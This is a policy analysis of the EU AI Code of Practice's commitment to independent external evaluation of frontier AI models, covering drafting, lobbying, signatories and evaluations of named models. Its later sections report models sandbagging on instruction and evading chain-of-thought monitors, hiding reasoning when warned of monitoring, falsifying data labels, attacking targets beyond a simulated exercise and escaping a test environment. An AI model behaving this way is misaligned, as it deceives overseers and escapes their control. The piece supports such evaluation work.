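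Evaluators can avoid this limit by running their analysis on the developer's servers. A simple probe for one layer, trained there to detect signs of sandbagging, might be only 20 kilobytes. The evaluators could download it and its accuracy score in a moment. The developer would have to let them run their own code and check that the code was not secretly sending out anything else.

Confidential computing, which isolates a computation in a secure enclave, could protect both the signatory and the evaluator. The Code lists it as a way to protect weights in use, "as appropriate". It is less practical for routine evaluations because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Such tools probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale.

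Simpler precautions barely hinder evaluators. A developer can create accounts that expire automatically, give each person only the access their task needs, and divide sensitive tasks between people. If it is more worried about its documents than its model, it can share fewer documents and give deeper access to the model to compensate, although one cannot always substitute for the other.

### How strict should a signatory be?

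Developers have good reasons to be strict. They bear most of the commercial loss if an evaluator leaks a secret, and the theft of a dangerous model could harm the public. The risk also grows with the number of evaluators. If eight organisations each have an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 8%. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous, secure and fit-for-purpose assessments, and that capability evaluations lack technical standards.

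Security also takes staff time. Someone has to build the interface, supervise visitors and approve software, and a developer may have few people with the right experience. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single liaison for each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

Evaluators can reply that heavy restrictions make their findings less reliable and, as the Future of Life Institute told the Commission, affect how much others can trust those findings. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks with methods that other industries already use, such as document review rooms, escorts and staff screening.

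*Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. It also maps the risks of different kinds of access and proposes security controls. RUSI, the British defence think tank that published the report, discloses that Google supported the project (RUSI, 2026). This makes the recommendation more notable, because it would be convenient for a developer to treat security as a reason to share less.

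The evaluators have the better argument for deep access in general, but the developers have the better argument for keeping that access on their own servers. Most evaluators do not need to possess the weights and would be safer without them. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can therefore require less security from the evaluator. It should not make the evaluator work through a heavily restricted interface and also match the security of a large technology company.

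### When does a condition become a refusal?

A condition amounts to refusing access if qualified evaluators cannot reasonably accept it, or if accepting it would prevent them from meeting the testing standards in Appendix 3. This rule follows from the duty to provide "adequate" access, though the Code does not state it directly. Without it, a signatory could promise access to activations and gradients but attach terms that prevent anyone from using them.

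The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how to interpret the Code in such cases, although it deals with responsibilities inside companies. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should prefer a reading that gives a rule practical effect. The Code's recital on interpretation also calls for reading the Code in light of its purpose.

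Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. The principle mainly limits public authorities, so an evaluator could not simply invoke it against a private company. But the Code includes the first two parts of the test in its definition of "appropriate", and its recital on cooperation mentions "proportionate protection of sensitive information". The principle also protects developers, because the AI Office should not insist on risky access when safer access would answer the same question.

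### A broad non-disclosure agreement

A developer might ask evaluators to keep everything they learn secret forever, including their own results, and to get its consent before speaking to anyone.

This goes well beyond the wording of Appendix 3.5, which covers only commercially confidential information that evaluators need. A finding that the model can plan a cyber attack is not a trade secret just because it would embarrass the company.

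The agreement also conflicts with other parts of the chapter. Measure 7.3 allows evaluators to describe their access directly to the AI Office, and Measure 7.4 lets them keep control over publication. The developer could reply that Measure 7.4 also respects "existing confidentiality obligations", but the provision on publication would have almost no practical effect if a developer could override it with a broad enough contract.

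A narrower agreement would protect the developer's secrets just as well. It could list the types of information that are secret, let the developer request redactions only for those, and let evaluators speak freely to the AI Office, which has its own confidentiality duties. It should also let evaluators publish the terms of their access. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to be open about these terms, their methods and their findings. Readers of other evaluations need the same information to judge how far to trust a reassuring result.

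The Commission's procedure for fining developers offers a useful model. A company facing a fine may appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to read confidential documents in the Commission's file, including other companies' submissions. They may not share the documents outside the group or use them for anything except that case and related proceedings. They must report any job they take with the accused company or a competitor during the investigation or the following three years. These rules are strict, but they apply to named people and a defined purpose. A signatory could adopt similar terms for its training data and internal reports while leaving evaluators free to publish their own findings.

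### A demand for national security clearance

Now suppose an American developer accepts only evaluators with a US government security clearance.

Appendix 3.5 lists three qualifications, and a security clearance is not one of them. The list is not introduced with "including", which would have left it open. Point (1) of Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks but does not require a government to carry them out.

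Requiring evaluators to hold a security clearance has a legitimate aim, since it might well reduce the risk of an insider stealing the model. It is much harder to show that the requirement is necessary, because an ordinary background check and a restricted interface would provide much of the same protection. The burden would also be severe, because governments normally grant clearances only to their own nationals, for work that requires them. Most European universities could not supply a team, however good their security was, so making clearance a general condition would amount to refusing access.

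If the test itself uses classified information, for example about nuclear weapons, the law would require evaluators to have a security clearance, whatever the signatory preferred. The signatory should still consider a proxy evaluation instead. It could also use a cleared team for the nuclear test and other evaluators for hacking and manipulation.

### Testing only on the developer's premises under observation

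The Code expressly allows on-site testing after release, and nothing in Appendix 3.5 rules it out before release, so requiring it does not in itself amount to refusing access. It may be the best choice for evaluators who need to read confidential reports or work with gradients. A signatory would find it hard to justify requiring it of a team that only wants to send prompts to a version already on sale.

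Limited opening hours can make an otherwise acceptable condition unacceptable. If the room is open for eight hours on each of 20 business days, evaluators get 160 hours with the model. Over the same four weeks, an always-available API would give them 672. The developer can make up much of the difference by letting automated tests run overnight or by extending the evaluation. It should also let evaluators install their own tools, because otherwise they may spend the first week rebuilding software they already have.

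Observing evaluators is a bigger problem before release. An escort can check who enters the room and which devices they bring. But an employee who reads the prompts and takes notes without the evaluators' permission would break the ban on storing or analysing tests, and so would a system that records the screens. The signatory and the evaluators could agree on a camera that shows the door and the desks but not the screens. After release, the looser rule on test data gives the signatory more freedom to watch.

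## How was the commitment negotiated, and which developers signed or refused?

The experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final text. They first asked for outside testing in general terms, then limited it to certain cases, and finally made it the default with exemptions. By August 2026, 21 companies had signed the Code, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused, and the main Chinese developers were not listed as signatories.

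### The first draft asked for "sufficient" testing

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, weeks after drafting began. Under Sub-Measure 17.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The drafters suggested the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers.

This version had no exemptions, but its wording was so loose that developers would rarely have needed them. The drafters did not define "sufficient", so a company could have claimed to comply after anything from a full evaluation of every risk to two days of red-teaming by a consultant. Evaluators would get "enough time, model access, and compute budget". The draft listed access after release and protection from retaliation only as examples of what a signatory could offer.

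The drafters printed a list of open questions about these gaps beside the text. They asked when outside assessment would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how to allow for the "current immaturity of the industry".

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for outside audits of this kind. The closest text is Recital 114, which mentions testing models, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals explain a law's aims but do not create duties on their own. A developer can read "or" as letting it choose between the two, while the drafters could read "as appropriate" to mean that some cases call for external testing.

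### The second draft limited it to some risks

The drafters received 354 written comments on the first draft and met developers in dedicated workshops, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that developers thought the field of outside evaluation was too young for strict mandates and feared that the measure would become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants continued to insist on mandatory testing before release.

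The drafters responded by reversing the default. A signatory would need outside assessors for a given risk only if one of two conditions applied:

- it could not provide "sufficient evidence" that the model posed no additional risk beyond models already on the EU market;
- it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the assessment required secret national security information.

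If a good-faith search then failed, the signatory could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report. The drafters said this followed their interpretation of Recital 114.

Two proposed provisions addressed the fear of pre-approval. The Model Report would be due only at release, so the AI Office would not have to read the external evaluators' findings beforehand. Developers could also reject the evaluators' recommendations if they recorded the disagreement in the report. Under the final text, signatories explain whether and how the evaluators' input informed their decision, which is a less direct requirement than recording disagreements.

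Some parts of the second draft were more favourable to outside evaluators than anything in later versions. The AI Office would keep a list of recognised assessors, and a developer that picked one from the list would not have to justify its choice. The final criteria include no such list, so each signatory has to justify its choice of evaluators. Under the second draft, signatories would also provide "secure and non-restrictive access" to their models after release and work towards giving more evaluators access to model internals.

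### The third draft made outside assessment the default

The drafters received another 336 submissions and published their third draft on 11 March 2025, still hoping to finish in May (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Under this draft, outsiders would assess "all systemic risks identified" unless the model was safely derived from an earlier one or similarly safe to one already on the market. A developer could no longer avoid outside assessment by citing its own staff's expertise.

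The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought this draft made it harder for developers to exclude themselves from independent assessment but weakened the safeguards overall.

In return, developers got several concessions. The duty would begin only on 2 November 2025, to give them time to find assessors. They could turn down an assessor who would not protect trade secrets, even if that left them without one. "Non-restrictive access" became a research programme with API access and free credits for non-commercial work. The list of possible testers also no longer included the AI Office, after developers objected to their regulator assessing models before release.

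Measure II.4.11 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out what both internal and external evaluation teams would receive, including fine-tuning, logits, chains of thought, high rate limits and a model without safeguards. White-box access, which the drafters defined to include the full weights, would depend on a case-by-case assessment. But signatories would provide only "the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous model evaluations". The example of 20 business days for testing also dates from this draft.

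### What changed in the final text

| Subject | Third draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' task | "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" | Model evaluations | Outsiders test the model, but do not have to review the rest of the risk assessment |
| Depth of access | "lowest level of access sufficient" | "adequate" access | Removes an explicit ceiling |
| Kinds of access | Names fine-tuning, and full weights in some cases | Names activations, gradients and logits, but neither fine-tuning nor weights | Evaluators have to argue for fine-tuning |
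| Similar models | Benchmark scores "all lower or equal" | Negligible margin of error; minor gains may not count | Makes the exemption easier to claim |
| Example of a public call | "at least two weeks" | 20 business days | Doubles the time for evaluators to respond |
| Delay to publication | "at most 30 days" | 30 business days | Adds about 12 days |
| Test data after release | No storage or analysis without permission | Analysis allowed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Gives the developer more insight into the tests |

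The first change in the table is probably the most important. An outside assessor who reviews a whole risk assessment can object that the developer has overlooked a way to misuse the model, or has set its limit for acceptable risk too high. An evaluator who only tests the model may never see those choices. Signatories can still invite a wider review, but Appendix 3.5 does not require one.

It is harder to say whether the changes to access strengthened or weakened the commitment. The final text removes the ceiling on access, so a developer can no longer answer a request for activations by saying that a lower level of access would be just sufficient. But the final text is also less specific. The third draft defined grey-box and white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues criticise the final version for leaving unclear what "appropriate" access means in practice.

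Outside assessment also lost its place as a separate commitment, which makes the promise easier to overlook, but no less binding on a signatory.

The second and third drafts came with notes explaining why the drafters had made each change. The final chapter has no such notes, so readers often cannot tell whose arguments prevailed in the last round.

### Microsoft wanted encouragement, not a duty

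Two of the most detailed industry submissions on this subject are in the German parliament's lobby register. The papers do not name an author, but the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists them under Microsoft Deutschland GmbH. The company sent them to the German economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. It sent the second nine days after the deadline for written comments on the third draft, but governments still had influence because member states sit on the AI Board, which had to assess whether the Code was adequate.

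In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators "sufficient time, engineering support, compute budgets" and non-restrictive access. It argued that this went far beyond existing norms, under which companies gave selected assessors access with strict guidelines and confidentiality terms. It wanted the Code to recognise alternatives for the period after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

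Microsoft's April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to make all outside assessment optional. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage such assessment before release only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and the developer could find qualified assessors. It also wanted less emphasis on white-box and grey-box access, data and compute.

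The second condition would have excused the largest companies almost entirely. A developer that employs its own virologists and security researchers can nearly always say it has enough expertise, even though hiring more experts does not make its own testing independent.

Microsoft had a better case on the law. The Act does not mandate outside testing, and Recital 114 mentions internal testing as an option. Companies that don't sign the code can expect closer scrutiny from the regulator, which weakens the usual reply that a voluntary code can ask for more than the legal minimum because companies are free not to sign. Microsoft was also right that there were few expert assessors and no settled standards for judging them. This supports an exemption for companies that look for an assessor and can't find one, but it is a weak reason to make every external evaluation optional.

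Two other Microsoft requests would also have affected evaluators. Microsoft wanted to remove harmful manipulation from the risks that every signatory must examine, because it considered manipulation hard to measure in a model in isolation, but the drafters kept it. Microsoft also warned that requirements such as a doctorate would exclude assessors with less conventional backgrounds. The third draft already accepted equivalent experience, and the final text also allows transferable experience in very new fields.

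These papers represent one company, but the drafters described similar complaints from developers. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned more broadly that this kind of influence could let the big American technology companies turn the Code into a document that merely legitimised what they already did. He also complained that the role of external evaluations was still unclear.

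### Interface wanted a mandate

Writing for the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati published the opposite proposal on 20 March 2025, nine days after the third draft of the Code. They wanted outside assessment to be the default, with developers excused only if they had searched for an assessor for four weeks and failed to find one.

They mainly argued that EU law already requires independent checks on much simpler products, such as syringes and boilers. They also pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the largest platforms face outside scrutiny every year even though the market for such assessments is young. The Digital Services Act example is a good answer to the claim that the field must mature first. But it can also support Microsoft's reading of the AI Act, because it shows that EU legislators know how to require outside scrutiny of technology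 companies, and they did not write such a requirement into Article 55.

Soder and Oueslati also argued that outside assessments would help European businesses that build products on these models. A large car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up has to accept a model on the developer's terms. Independent evidence would let it judge whether the model was sound. But the start-up would need to see that evidence, and the final Code does not require signatories to publish evaluators' reports.

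In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, also supported mandatory outside evaluation for at least some models. It thought evaluators needed a broad range of expertise and that independent assessment would build trust in the results.

### Which side came closer?

The final text is closer to interface's proposal. It makes outside evaluation the default, and its example of a public call lasts four weeks, as Soder and Oueslati had suggested. It also keeps the provisions on time, compute and engineering support, despite Microsoft's objections.

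The Code has two exemptions from external evaluation, but interface wanted only one, for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. The other exemption, for similarly safe models, will probably cover far more releases. It resembles Microsoft's first condition, that outside assessment makes sense when a model adds risk. The Code also gives the four-week call only as an example of a proper search, whereas interface proposed it as a fixed requirement.

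Microsoft lost most clearly on the burden of explanation. The final text requires a developer that releases a model without outside evaluators to explain why to the AI Office, whereas Microsoft's proposal would have required no justification from a developer that never invited any.

### Who signed

The European Commission listed these signatories at the beginning of August 2026:

| Group | Companies |
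|---|---|
| Frontier developers that signed the Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Other companies that signed the Code | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |

The length of the list is a little misleading, because only developers of models with systemic risk need the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission does not indicate which of the smaller companies signed that chapter. A developer with no such model may sign it voluntarily but must then specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to. The six frontier developers and xAI matter most for outside evaluators.

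xAI made the same promises about evaluators as the other six. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Microsoft signed despite its objections. CIO Insider's *Microsoft to Sign the EU's Code of Practice to Assist Businesses* (2025) had reported on 19 July that the company's president indicated it would probably sign.

OpenAI announced that it would sign the Code if the AI Board approved the existing version. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented the Code largely as a continuation of the company's own practices, including its safety framework, published system cards and network of outside red-teamers. It devoted much more space to data centres, education and start-ups than to safety. OpenAI's existing practice did not by itself satisfy the new commitment, because the company recruits its own red-teamers, while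 the commitment calls for independent evaluators with access to chains of thought, a helpful-only version of the model and four weeks to test.

### Who refused

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He predicted that it would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe. His statement did not single out external evaluation. Meta was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories a year later.

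Microsoft had also complained that the drafts went beyond the Act but still signed the Code, so this complaint alone does not explain Meta's refusal. Meta may have judged the benefits of signing differently, or objected more strongly to other parts of the Code, such as the copyright chapter.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and the other main Chinese developers are not on the list either, and none appears to have publicly explained why. Many of their models have downloadable weights, so evaluators can test them after release without asking permission. But before release, the lack of a commitment matters more for these models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

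### What refusal means

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the AI Act if it places its models on the EU market. The European Commission says such a company must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to explain how those measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's.

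Refusing to sign can also create more work for a developer. The AI Office will know less about how the developer manages risk, so it may request more information, and more access to run its own evaluations, throughout each model's life.

It is unclear whether "other adequate means" must include outside evaluators. A company can argue that Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who must do it, and that Recital 114 expressly allows internal testing. The AI Office can reply that Article 55 also requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which it may not be able to do properly without outside evaluators. A gap analysis would show that the company had not used them, and the company would have to explain what it did instead.

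The best reading is that a non-signatory does not have to copy Appendix 3.5, but needs a convincing substitute for an independent check when a model has substantially new capabilities. It could let a government institute test the model, or hire an auditor to repeat a sample of its internal tests. Relying entirely on its own staff would be easier to defend for a minor update than for a model that set new records in hacking.

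In either case, a non-signatory has not promised evaluators 20 business days, free access after release or freedom from retaliation, so they get only what their contract with the company provides.

The Commission may be able to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign it. The Decoder's report on the first draft cited Recital 117 of the Act, under which the Commission can approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. According to the report, this would give the outside tests the force of law. So far, the Commission and the AI Board have only confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool, and the Commission still describes it as voluntary.

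### Signatories can leave

A signatory may withdraw its signature at any time. The Commission's published answers do not mention a notice period or a duty to give reasons. A company that left would be in the same position as one that had never signed, so it could abandon its promises to evaluators more easily than a duty under the Act.

A signatory could also decline to sign an updated Code, for example if it disliked a stricter definition of "adequate" access. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by mid-2027, and it will invite signatories to sign any updated text. The Commission has not explained whether a company that declined could keep relying on the old version to show that it complies with the Act.

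## How have the signatories carried out the commitment?

The fullest public evidence comes from OpenAI. In May 2026 it published a governance framework written partly for the Code, and in September, a month after enforcement began, it published a long safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. Outside evaluators tested Astra for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and some had access to a helpful-only version or raw chains of thought. But one evaluator had only three days, and in its framework OpenAI says only that it "may" use outside evaluation. There is less evidence on other signatories, and published criteria for evaluators who want access after release are hard to find for any of them.

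### What evaluators got in 2025

Frontier developers used outside evaluators before they signed the Code. OpenAI says it has done so since the launch of GPT-4, and describes the work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of a model.

The terms of access varied. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release, with some background and technical information. For GPT-5, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and noted that no other report on its website had needed such approval. The disclosure was useful because a company that can approve a report can also ask for changes to it.

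Charnock and colleagues found some improvement in access by January 2026. Evaluators could read chains of thought in some recent tests, and a few had more time. But access was still inconsistent, evaluators often could not verify what developers told them, and most tests lasted days rather than weeks. Developers had often arranged these tests voluntarily, so they could shorten or drop them. If the Code is working, evaluators should by now have deeper and more dependable access.

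### OpenAI's framework says "may"

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework devotes one paragraph to outside experts. It states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that this "may include independent third-party evaluators". The input could also consist of stress tests of safeguards, commissioned research, or opinions for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses proposed releases.

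Appendix 3.5 requires OpenAI to involve outside evaluators unless an exemption applies. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention a minimum testing period, the access that evaluators will get or how OpenAI chooses them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it considers third-party evaluations when deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. It also uses outside experts' recommendations, "as available and appropriate", to help justify accepting a risk.

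The wording may be loose because the document is only the public summary of OpenAI's full Safety and Security Framework, which goes to the AI Office and may contain a firmer promise. By signing the Code, OpenAI also committed to Appendix 3.5, regardless of what the summary leaves out. But evaluators and customers can read only the summary, and OpenAI could have copied more specific wording from METR's public-domain template. That template, last updated in November 2025, has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and independent evaluators after release.

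OpenAI's practice may well be better than the wording of its framework. When it announced the framework, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, also cites the company's network of red-teamers and its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. This is evidence that OpenAI regularly has outsiders test its models, but an evaluator could not use it to insist on four weeks of access to the next one.

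OpenAI promises to assess its framework every 12 months, to write a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code, and to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. Replacing "may" with "will, unless an exemption applies" in the framework would be a good first change.

### Who tested GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could hardly have excused it from an outside cyber evaluation as "similarly safe" to an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety report, describes these outside evaluations of the model's capabilities and behaviour:

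| Evaluator | What it tested | Access described | Time described |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks | Biological knowledge, multi-step biology tasks, refusals | Pre-release version, helpful-only version for biology, two versions with safeguards | None given |
| Irregular, an AI security company | Finding and exploiting software flaws, long cyber attacks | The model, in test environments without public internet access | None given |
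| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version, with chains of thought on two days | Three days |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage of safety research, ability to evade monitoring | The model and its raw chains of thought | "Limited" for the monitoring tests |
| Gray Swan, which makes red-teaming tools | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | Version with safeguards | None given |

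The card contains summaries of these evaluations rather than the evaluators' full reports. None of the summaries mentions activations, gradients or logits.

The evaluations cover three of the four risks that every signatory must examine, but not harmful manipulation. In its framework, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. The argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and real audiences, which a test of the model alone cannot reproduce. But Microsoft made a similar argument during the drafting, and the drafters kept manipulation on the list. Since the duty to use outside evaluators applies to each risk separately, OpenAI needs either an evaluator for manipulation or one of the two exemptions.

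A smaller gap exists within the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where SecureBio's tests were about biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The Code treats all four kinds of weapon as one risk, so a good biology evaluation might be enough on a literal reading, but the AI Office would learn very little from it about whether Astra could help someone make a nerve agent. For nuclear risks, OpenAI could use the proxy tests that the Code suggests for classified subjects.

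OpenAI also got outside help that does not count as external evaluation. A drug discovery company supplied unpublished measurements of a human protein, academics supplied unpublished data on viruses, and 14 outside experts helped set thresholds for the new biology tests. Unpublished data are useful because the model cannot have memorised the answers. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and decided how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities and how to interpret the scores, whereas Appendix 3.5 calls for outsiders to do that work.

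### Three days to test for deception

Apollo's results initially looked reassuring. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. In a further 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, and Astra falsified none.

According to OpenAI's summary, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of testing and the evaluation was so short. Astra's reasoning included statements that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

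Apollo had fast access to the model and collected 30,000 runs of a single task, so the number of runs did not limit its testing. If a behaviour never appears in 20,000 independent runs, its true rate under the same conditions is probably below about 0.015%. But if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, more runs will only give the same result. Evaluators therefore have to build scenarios that the model treats as real work, check whether it does, and revise them if it doesn't. This takes weeks of design work, which extra computing power cannot replace.

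Apollo also had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. A developer could fix this with little effort by giving evaluators the same access to the previous model as to the new one.

Three days is far less than the 20 business days in the Code, but that figure is only an example, so OpenAI did not necessarily break its commitment. OpenAI might also regard the UK institute as its main evaluator for loss of control and Apollo as an extra, though that defence would be stronger if the institute had had plenty of time.

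The UK institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, where it could not reach any real systems. In the simulation, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by contributing malicious code to a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

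As before, the result is hard to interpret because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card, so OpenAI released the model before the institute could answer it.

The institute reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis of whether people can monitor Astra. It did not complete the agentic tests, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, so it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. Monitoring matters most for agents, because a model that only answers questions has fewer opportunities to do damage unseen.

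### In-house testers went further than outsiders

Irregular found that Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, solving 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's own experts got a more worrying result. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task), but no suggestions about where to look. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the defences of a hardened operating system within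 12 hours.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. A reader who had seen only Irregular's outside evaluation might have rated it lower. This gap does not prove that Irregular had fewer resources than OpenAI's own team, because the two sets of tests used different targets and methods. But outsiders cannot rule that out, because the card gives neither Irregular's testing time nor its computing budget. The Code says external evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as in-house teams, and in this case a difference in resources could change the conclusion about the model.

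The disagreement also shows that outside evaluators do not always reach the harsher conclusion. In this case, the developer raised the concern and the outside evaluators partly confirmed it. An evaluator with too little time or computing power can make a model look safer than the developer believes it is.

### Better access for biology

SecureBio's access came closest to the Code's list. SecureBio could test Astra both with its training to refuse and in a "helpful-only" version without it, and OpenAI switched off the safety filters for the capability tests. On one task, which asked agents to reproduce published biological AI models, the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

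SecureBio did not use the helpful-only version for every test, which makes one of its headline figures harder to interpret. On SecureBio's virology test, the ordinary pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8%, excluding questions it refused to answer. In OpenAI's own test, which used 322 virology questions from SecureBio, Astra got 55.8% right, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct. Excluding refusals, as SecureBio did, would give about 60%.

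These differences are small, but they could matter near a threshold. A model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, so leaving out refused questions removes some of the evidence the evaluator most needs. Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit on the model's score. Asking the helpful-only version the same questions would largely avoid the problem, and SecureBio had that version.

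### Chains of thought may no longer be enough

Some evaluators of Astra could read the model's reasoning, which METR could not do when it tested o3. However, OpenAI's experiments suggest that this access has become less valuable.

When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI model read the chains of thought to look for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed. It had caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

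OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret. Astra sandbagged because it was instructed to, so the experiment is evidence that it can do so, but not that it tends to. When OpenAI only told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the monitor did about as well as before on the multiple-choice test. But in a separate hacking exercise, the same kind of warning led Astra to write down much less of its reasoning, so the monitor missed some attacks.

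An outside evaluator who reads Astra's chains of thought faces the same problem as OpenAI's monitor and has less time to deal with it. This strengthens the case for giving evaluators access to activations. OpenAI is looking into activation-based monitoring as an alternative. If its own staff come to rely on activations to detect sandbagging, OpenAI will struggle to argue that outside evaluators do not need them.

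Even the chains of thought are not always available to people outside the company. The ordinary user interface shows summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and the UK institute found that it left out up to 80% of these summaries on long simulated hacking tasks. Researchers who test the released model through a paid account would therefore miss most of the reasoning on the kind of task where they need it most. Under Measure 3.5, selected evaluators should get the full text.

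### Anthropic's outside tests

Anthropic also uses outside evaluators. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and added that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

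Outside confirmation is most useful for close calls, and the biological judgement was the close call here. Anthropic's summary cites METR on AI research but names no outside evaluator for that judgement, though the company may have consulted one. The phrase "consistent with" also means little to readers unless they know how thorough METR's test was, because a brief test that could not have detected a problem would be consistent with almost any conclusion.

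A later report better shows what outsiders can add. While testing Claude Mythos 5.1, an external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident "for transparency" and itself rated it as low severity. That rating may be right, but readers could judge it better if the partner's own description of the incident appeared next to it.

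Evaluators who relied on public access had a harder time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5, with additional safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5. The model refused some of their prompts and passed others to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every task.

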